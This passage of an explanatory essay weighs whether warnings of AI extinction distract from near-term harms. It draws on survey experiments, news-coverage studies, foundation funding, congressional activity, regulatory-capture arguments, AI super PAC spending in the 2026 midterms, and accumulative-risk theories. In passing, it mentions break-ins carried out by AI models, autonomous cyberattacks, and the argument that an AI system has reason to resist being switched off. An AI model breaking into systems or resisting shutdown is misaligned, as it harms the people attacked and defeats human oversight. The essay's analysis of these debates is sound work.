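Therefore, talk of existential risk does distract from those harms.

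For each alleged effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts against near-term harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. (The claims about hype and executives are mostly about who profits from the talk.) They reject the second premise because attention to one danger doesn't always come at the expense of another. But they concede that there can be trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover may consider useless. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the reasoning.

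The claim that talk of extinction distracts from near-term harms can mean three things. Such talk might make the public worry less about those harms, lead institutions to spend less money and staff time on them, or lead legislators to take up fewer of them. Although a newspaper reader can easily worry about both kinds of risk at once, a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

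The answer also depends on whether critics mean the share of attention that near-term harms receive or the amount. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about the dangers of AI, 90 about near-term harms and 10 about extinction. After a public warning about extinction, it runs 150, of which 105 are about near-term harms and 45 about extinction. The share about near-term harms has fallen from 90% to 70%, but there are 15 more of those stories than before. The warning distracted readers from near-term harms only if the paper would otherwise have run more than 105 stories about them, and nobody can observe that directly.

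### An experiment with 10,800 people

The best evidence on public worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online survey experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three studies, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, so they couldn't quietly pick the best-looking results afterwards.

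In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

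Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The "capability" question asked them how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up probability with severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

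| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
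| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take values below 0.05 seriously. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of these were false, about three or four would have P values below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards.

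The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, without making them think it was less capable of immediate harm. If anything, their ratings of its capacity for immediate harm rose slightly.

The exception is the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, as we would expect if talk of extinction were a distraction. The drop was clearly significant before the adjustment and missed the usual threshold for significance by 0.001 afterwards, and such a narrow miss isn't a good reason to ignore it. A better reason is that perceived impact rose slightly in the third study, which had more participants and used the same question. But participants in the third study rated every statement rather than one chosen at random, and all of them were American, while half of those in the second were British, so a real effect among British readers remains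 possible.

The impact question may also be a poor measure. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, which is odd if they took the question literally, since human extinction would be far worse than misinformation. They rated immediate risks clearly higher on likelihood and capability, whichever headlines they had read.

The paper's title is stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. That caution seems right, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what months of coverage do. Participants could also give every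 danger a high score on a rating scale, whereas people have to choose when deciding which article to read or which campaign to support.

Richards and colleagues, who think talk of extinction does distract, suggest that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society comes to focus on the same thing. An experiment in which everyone answers alone would miss this. The participants also weren't newspaper editors, foundation officers or members of Congress. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals, but not as an answer to whether it shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

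### Searches, followers and headlines

In an earlier analysis, from late 2023, Grunewald tried to measure distraction outside an experiment by looking at what happened after concern about extinction surged that spring. Swoboda and colleagues rely on this analysis. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the catastrophe camp.

Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. In the model, general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and a near-term topic, and interest in extinction may also directly affect interest in the near-term topic. Controlling for general interest in AI is supposed to isolate this direct effect. The model works only if nothing else affects both kinds of interest, and Grunewald admits that something else probably does. For example, a prominent interview with a critic of extinction talk would raise both.

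Of the 14 near-term topics, people and organisations he examined, 10 showed no effect distinguishable from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, by 0.3. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. These mixed results don't support either side much. "Copyright" is also a poor measure, since most people who search for it aren't thinking about AI. In the model, interest in extinction even slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, who is known for working on extinction risk, so some of these effects are probably noise.

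Grunewald also found that well-known critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge. Three, including Bender and Arvind Narayanan, saw sudden jumps. But some people may have followed these critics for their arguments about extinction, without paying any more attention to wage theft or wrongful arrests.

News coverage is a more direct measure. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines English-language articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the 2023 surge. A language model found 12,385 articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into seven categories, so an article could count in more than one. In the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic and environmental harms and 31.1% covered malicious use. Only 20% covered failures and limits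 of AI systems, the category that includes extinction.

Extinction's share must have been even lower, because that category also includes stories about ordinary chatbots with weak safeguards. Left-leaning American outlets focused on those chatbots, while right-leaning ones wrote more about mass harm and loss of control. However, Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because many were behind paywalls. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three prominent American dailies, fills some of this gap and found that they too emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

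Positive coverage of AI may take more space from near-term harms than coverage of extinction does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story. It also mentions plenty of sensational pieces about killer robots, but these are a different problem from newspapers reprinting companies' product announcements.

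Some evidence points the other way. An industry report described by Marketing-Interactive found that frightening coverage focuses heavily on loss of human control, along with privacy and automation, while the public is far more afraid of cybercrime and misinformation. This may well be true of the most frightening stories, but they could be a small part of all stories about harm. The finding also suggests, as the experiments did, that readers don't simply adopt the fears the media present.

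All of these measurements predate the wave of coverage in September 2026. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, a public radio programme from that month, describes the debate as "feverish", and extinction's share of the coverage almost certainly rose. Nobody seems to have published counts yet showing whether stories about children or jobs became rarer. Mollick could therefore be right about the autumn of 2026, even though the earlier data don't support him.

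### Money and staff

Philanthropists kept funding work on near-term harms after the 2023 surge. *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* (The Star, August 2023) reported that much of their growing spending on AI went to "ethical AI", meaning work on AI's harmful effects, and "technology for good". Grunewald's grant data also show continued funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year as its previous grant in 2021. In November ten American foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million on efforts focused on current harms. Since foundations often take months to decide on a grant, these figures are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in funding than against a slow decline.

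More recent figures are patchy, but they don't show a decline either. Almeida (2026), writing for a company that serves grant-seekers, counts in *AI Ethics Grants* half a billion dollars from ten foundations for AI ethics, fairness and governance, and $40 million from one call for proposals by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. These figures don't show that near-term work receives twelve times as much, because one call for proposals is only part of what a funder spends.

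That funder, now called Coefficient Giving, made 184 grants from its fund for advanced AI in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which estimates that about 70 of the funder's roughly 180 staff work on AI safety. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosophical critique of the extinction argument, cites another large sum, the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received. The paper dates the money to 2024, but it came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency that became widely known in 2024. The gift was made before ChatGPT was released, so the talk of extinction that followed the release can't have caused it.

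These sums show that catastrophic risk has rich supporters, but not that their money would otherwise have gone to near-term work. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety and global health. If its donors had not been concerned about AI extinction, they might have bought more malaria nets rather than funded research into biased hiring software. Grunewald makes the same point about attention, which extinction risk could draw from subjects unrelated to AI.

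The critics have a better example in how governments use their staff. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, when concern about extinction was at its height. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some of the people best able to test new models therefore spend little time on bias, one of the harms critics care about most. But the government also announced a new team at the institute to work on criminal misuse of AI, including child abuse imagery, so the institute didn't drop near-term harms altogether. Nobody has shown that ministers would have hired the same specialists to study bias if they had been less worried about catastrophe.

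### What legislators spend their time on

Grunewald found mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction distracted policymakers in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models. At the British AI summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. He counts the summit as some evidence that extinction crowded out other concerns, but weaker evidence than it looks, because governments can deal with many current harms at home and need summits mainly for global ones.

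American state legislators hardly discussed extinction. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of 18 state committees on AI, nearly all from 2023 or later. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the reports and misinformation in 44%. Only 13%, which must mean two or three reports, mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none covered AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with people, while 48% of the research documents in a large collection on AI risks discussed that risk. The committees also wrote about AI's benefits in more depth than its risks.

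The picture in Congress was similar at the start of 2026. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. Only about 20 of the 535 members appeared to take human-level AI seriously, and around a third of those were mainly worried about losing a race to China. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members. The blogger admits that the scores are noisy, and politicians can have worries they don't discuss in public. But a subject that so few members discussed could hardly have displaced much else from the agenda.

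Committees had meanwhile considered AI's effects on children. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* mentions hearings on chatbots in both the Senate and the House. At the House hearing, one congressman asked whether children might come to look up to a chatbot as a sort of parent, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on O&I Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots*. In March 2026, a Senate subcommittee moved further from the subject of extinction with a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes it as a deliberate turn towards AI's uses in health care, manufacturing and robotics. That turn did little for people worried about near-term harms either.

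This changed over the summer. On August 10, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, members of the House sent the Speaker a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), asking him to immediately schedule open hearings with AI chief executives. A month later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Gold's sources thought a planned safety bill from senators including Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz was the only one with a chance before 2027.

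This is the critics' most useful evidence. If Congress will pass at most one AI bill in a given period, anyone who wants protection for children has to get it into that bill or wait. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because Congress might have passed nothing without the alarm. Talk also wasn't the only cause of the change. The title of IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* suggests that actual attacks, which are a near-term harm, also drew lawmakers' attention.

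### Worries that help each other, and the opposite complaint

Fear of extinction could also draw attention to near-term harms. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone may start to ask what harm it is already doing. The first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi is consistent with this idea: extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. But the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant in the third experiment, so the evidence that talk of extinction draws attention to near-term harms is hardly better than the evidence that it distracts from them.

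In politics, the two concerns often come up together. A House round table in April 2026 began with federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and with sexual deepfakes, and ended with fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the first replies to the 2023 extinction statement, has publicly said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks campaigners on the two sides have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

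Some people who worry about catastrophe think that talk of near-term harms distracts from extinction instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for two decades, has complained that smaller issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, praises much of what Anthropic's Jack Clark told a congressional hearing but objects that he emphasised "lesser concerns" and passed up chances to explain the larger danger. The state committee reports give this complaint a little support, since many mentioned bias or misinformation, though mostly in a cursory way, and none discussed loss of control. But the committees may have left it out because they considered it far-fetched or outside a state's powers, not because other issues distracted them.

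Catastrophe campaigners sometimes add that a halt to the development of more powerful AI would also slow job losses and give schools time to adapt, while a rule on companion chatbots would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. This is partly right, but a halt would leave today's chatbots and image generators in use, and the families suing OpenAI need rules for products that already exist.

### Which version survives?

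The claim that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about near-term harms has the weakest support. The only large experiments on it found no consistent effect, and people still rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction. Heavy coverage could still have a slower effect, as Mollick fears. The claim that talk of extinction diverts money from near-term harms is plausible for a single institution with a fixed staff, but foundation spending on these harms appears to have grown along with spending on catastrophic risk.

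The claim about legislators holds in a limited form. Time for hearings and votes is scarce, and since September 2026 a warning about extinction has helped to move one bill ahead of others. To show that this was a distraction, critics would need to name a measure against a near-term harm that had enough support to pass but lost its place on the schedule. A bill that was already stuck for other reasons wouldn't count.

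Even evidence that attention had moved would not show that it moved in the wrong direction. Postponing a bill on deepfakes by six months to deal with the risk of extinction is sensible if the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%, as Hubinger thinks, but a waste if the chance is close to zero. Ball calls talk of the apocalypse a distraction from AI's "real problems", which assumes that extinction isn't one of them.

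## Who gains from each framing

Many critics suspect that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because they profit from it. They often call this regulatory capture, which means that rules meant to protect the public serve the industry they govern. George Stigler, the economist best known for the idea, argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out.

A warning of extinction could help an AI company by advertising its product, since a system that might kill everyone must be very powerful. It could also shift attention away from what a chatbot said to a teenager last year and towards what a superintelligence might do in ten years. And it could lead to rules that only large firms can afford. If a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $10 million pays half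 its revenue. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, adds that companies use the subject to present themselves as careful.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes strict AI rules, made a version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because they sell alcohol illegally. The comparison is useful because it allows for sincere campaigners and profiteers on the same side.

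Extinction warnings work as advertising only if they attract more investment than they scare away. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people worry. For the warnings to protect companies from liability, courts or legislators would have to be more lenient because they were focused on future risks. Families were still filing new lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, a month after Coxon's warning, and there is little evidence that talk of extinction has drawn public attention away from present harms.

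Whether the claim about costly rules is true depends on how legislators write the rules. If a law applies only to companies with more than, say, $500 million in revenue, start-ups pay nothing to comply and the companies that issued the warnings pay the most.

### Testing the charge in 2026

Coxon's post appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Constantin reports that the row soon came to involve the sale. OpenAI's head of research published his own concerns for humanity the same week. A cynic could see these warnings as publicity, but it would be risky publicity, because an investor who hears that a product is powerful also hears that governments may restrict it. A good test would be to compare what investors were willing to pay just before and just after the warnings, but many other things affect an AI company's value, so the result would probably be unclear.

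In November, Amodei proposed compulsory testing and slower development. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability rather than government approval to discipline the companies, and thinks they should slow down without asking for anything in return.

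That is a fair challenge to a company that says it is endangering everyone. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone will lose to a less careful rival, which is also convenient for a company to believe. Amodei's plan gives mixed evidence of capture. Compulsory testing would burden small developers more than large ones if it applied to them. But the plan would also make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would mostly delay the leaders, including Anthropic.

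Sacks has interests of his own. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says he has extensive investments in AI and has steered Trump's policy to the industry's benefit. The group is not neutral, as the title suggests, but venture capitalists do make their money from the kind of start-up he says strict rules would hurt.

He made that argument in October about a bill that Anthropic had drafted, which leaked while circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed thresholds, because if the cost of computing halves every two years, a training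 run that costs $20 million today will cost $1.25 million in eight years, and more small firms will cross the threshold. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold over time or exempting firms with low revenue.

Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Both complaints could be right, since a law can be weak enough to suit Anthropic and still be expensive for a start-up. The best evidence of self-interest is probably that the draft would have overridden some state laws, which could spare every AI company, including Anthropic, from stricter rules. If this was capture, Anthropic stood to gain at least as much from the bill's weakness as from its strictness. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

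### Witnesses with less to gain

The profit motive doesn't explain Coxon's warnings well. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. If warnings do advertise AI, they could make that stake more valuable, but he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote the company.

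Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of negligence. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he feared it would. This admission makes him a more believable witness, but it also means he was mostly warning about the future rather than reporting misconduct he had seen.

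Many other people who warn of extinction don't work for AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics and members of civil society, who lacked the executives' possible financial interest, also signed the 2023 statement. Hinton had already left Google by then. Academics can still gain grants, invitations and fame. Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit research group whose donors include organisations concerned about extinction. But he was already one of the most cited scientists in the world, and he could have earned far more at an AI company. His involvement would be hard to explain if the extinction story were only a marketing scheme.

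### Industry also uses the near-term framing

Some executives have argued for focusing on present risks. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, called spending all our time debating extinction by a superintelligence "an absurd use of our time". That November Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out more immediate challenges.

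Both men worked for companies that build models, and rules meant to prevent catastrophe fall mainly on such companies. These rules were an especially clear threat to Meta, which at the time let people download and change its most capable models. If a law held developers responsible for whatever others later did with their models, Meta might have had to stop releasing its own.

Rules on near-term harms often fall on deployers, the organisations that use a model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model to decide which patients to see first. If the law makes each hospital spend $50,000 on checking it, the total cost is $50 million, and the developer pays nothing. If the developer had to test the model once for $2 million instead, the hospitals would save a great deal, although they might still have to check how it worked with their own patients. Rules on deployers can also favour large firms,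 because a small clinic would find the $50,000 check hardest to afford, just as a start-up would struggle most with a costly rule on developers.

But the near-term framing can also hurt developers. A law against addictive companion chatbots would restrict the companies that design them, and Meta has had to defend the design of its own products in court. Clegg and Gomez gain most from a narrower version, in which lawmakers regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Hanna and Bender, who have no such business to protect, want to stop harmful uses of AI, which would cost the industry much more.

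Advocacy groups gain money and influence when the public adopts their view of the problem. The Future of Life Institute can raise more from people who fear extinction, and AlgorithmWatch can raise more from people who fear unfair algorithms. Critics also sell books and newsletters, and lawyers for bereaved families earn fees if they win. Some donors have a more direct conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, also invested early in the company. Both could profit if safety rules favoured Anthropic over its rivals. But if the institute's campaign to stop the development of superintelligence succeeded, Tallinn's investment would probably lose much of its value.

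### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Campaign spending is better evidence of what AI companies and their investors want than speeches are. Much of this spending went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two rival networks.

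The super PAC network Leading the Future wants light regulation. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that it had received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one committee that appeals to Democratic voters and another for Republicans.

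| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light rules, set nationally and overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known funding | $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $40 million from Anthropic to the network's non-profit |
| Democratic committee | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican committee | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
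| Race of Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its gifts on election work, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But a gift that covers a group's other costs leaves it with more money for elections, and the non-profit doesn't have to disclose its donors. Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

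These sums fit poorly with the claim that the AI industry wants to scare politicians into regulating it. The larger network exists to stop regulation, and its donors include Andreessen, who accused others of seeking regulatory capture, and the president of OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Such a campaign could also serve the industry at the public's expense, without any talk of extinction. The capture argument still makes sense for Anthropic, though the company would spend its money in much the same way if it sincerely believed its own warnings.

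More than a quarter of the $79 million went on a single Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Bores, had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result didn't clearly show whether voters supported either network's policies.

Voters who saw the networks' advertisements often wouldn't have known that they had anything to do with AI. Leading the Future's committees praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns, found that Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. An industry-funded ad quoted by ArcaMax credits an Oregon Democrat with "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local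 jobs". The Gober ad came closer to the subject of AI, promising to promote American investment in technology and beat China, according to KION. Think Big attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE.

Candidates talked about the industry more openly. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races where Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding tech companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It had found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The ads most often tied tech companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates promised to protect children or warned of AI's dangers. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big tech companies and urges Democrats to keep going, so it has a reason to make the trend look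 large. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) describes a smaller pro-regulation committee, Tomorrow Together, which put $2.5 million into ads against two Republican senators.

The networks' spending had little visible success. The most Leading the Future spent on a close general election race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, but Republicans did badly in the election generally. Sledge calculated a few days before the vote that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

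### What a motive can and cannot show

Dismissing a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A surgeon who recommends an operation will earn money from it, which is a good reason to get a second opinion, but the patient may still need the operation.

Motives matter most when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something. Suppose a politician puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5% and thinks insiders are four times as likely to warn of one when the danger is real as when it isn't. A warning should then raise the estimate to about 17% (odds of 5 to 95 become 20 to 95). If insiders would issue the same warning either way because it benefits them, it provides no information, and the estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall to zero.

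People's motives matter much less when anyone can check their argument. The claim that an AI system has a reason to resist being switched off is equally strong whether Amodei or Bengio makes it, and Clegg's job at Meta didn't make present harms less real. A member of Congress can read Anthropic's bill, work out which companies would pay for it and what danger it would reduce, and rewrite the parts that mainly help Anthropic.

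## How near-term harms could add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers think the harms AI already does could build up to a catastrophe, so politicians don't have to choose between the two. If they are right, protecting jobs or fighting disinformation may also make a collapse less likely.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk is the chance that many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over the years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each do little damage add up.

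The decisive and accumulative cases differ in what causes the damage as well as in speed. In the decisive case, one very powerful system causes the damage everywhere, while in the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems damage different parts of society, and the damage interacts. For example, high unemployment leaves a government with less money for hospitals, and people who distrust that government ignore its advice in an epidemic.

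### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. She calls the scenario the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, falsehoods tailored to each person have made public debate nearly impossible, and people can't be sure that a message from a friend is real. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier diseases. Democracies and dictatorships both watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has failed to make up for the losses, partly because companies resisted the necessary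 taxes. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

In this scenario, civilisation is still standing when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that they obstruct efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors because conditions have changed abruptly. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may become impossible.

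The scenario makes a good case that harms can interact, but it depends on an enormous shock. In Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest disturbance can trigger a catastrophe once society is fragile enough, whereas a blackout across three continents would be a disaster in any society. The scenario also includes engineered diseases and major wars, which people worried about AI catastrophe already fear. It therefore doesn't show that lost jobs, disinformation and surveillance would be enough to cause a catastrophe on their own.

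The step from collapse to permanent collapse has the least support. Past civilisations have fallen without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19. The pandemic showed how quickly a shock can spread, but it is at least as good an example of recovery, since the world economy was growing again in 2021.

Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but she gives no probability for either. She also leaves two tasks to later research, which are establishing how much damage a society can take before it reaches a critical threshold and testing the idea in computer simulations.

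### AI as a risk factor

In an earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest claim that AI could be a risk factor, a concept they borrow from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not threaten humanity's survival by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it could push them to use or develop weapons that might kill everyone.

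Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already has such effects, mainly by changing who holds power and what information people receive. The table lists the main links they propose and how much support each has.

| Effect of AI | Danger it could raise | Proposed link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Nuclear or biological war | Tension makes a first strike or a new weapons programme more tempting | The false report about the Chinese ship brought two powers close to a clash, but nobody has measured the effect on the risk of war |
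| A race to build AI | Misaligned AI | Developers skip safety work to stay ahead | Insiders describe the pressure; how much safety work it has displaced is unknown |
| False and polarising content | A badly handled pandemic; climate change | People ignore advice and parliaments cannot agree | Good for vaccine misinformation; AI's share of the harm is unclear |
| Surveillance | A permanent dictatorship | The state can find and suppress its opponents | Surveillance has spread widely; permanence is speculation |
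| Stronger cyberattacks | Conflict between states | Attackers gain an advantage over defenders | AI-assisted attacks are increasing, but none is known to have started a war |

The pandemic link is probably the best supported. A government needs public trust to get people to isolate or accept a vaccine. Loomba and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, showed false claims about vaccines to people in Britain and the United States. The share who said they would definitely get vaccinated fell by about 6 percentage points in each country. The claims came from social media, where AI systems choose what users see, but the experiment didn't test how much those systems had helped the claims spread.

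A small increase in the chance of a catastrophe can add many expected deaths. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is 5%, and such a war would have a 1% chance of causing extinction. If AI raises the chance of war to 5.5%, it adds 1 in 20,000 to the risk of extinction (0.005 × 0.01), or 400,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. If a typical nuclear war would kill 100 million people, the same increase adds about 500,000 expected deaths even if humanity survives. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a risk factor can be worth reducing whatever one thinks about extinction.

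The paper offers no quantitative estimates. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judge rivalry between states especially important because it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider, but they call such conclusions highly uncertain. Counting links shows only how many routes someone has thought of, and one strong link could matter more than five weak ones. The paper also deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could reduce risks, such as speeding up vaccine research, so it can't show whether AI makes the world more dangerous overall.

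### Gradual disempowerment

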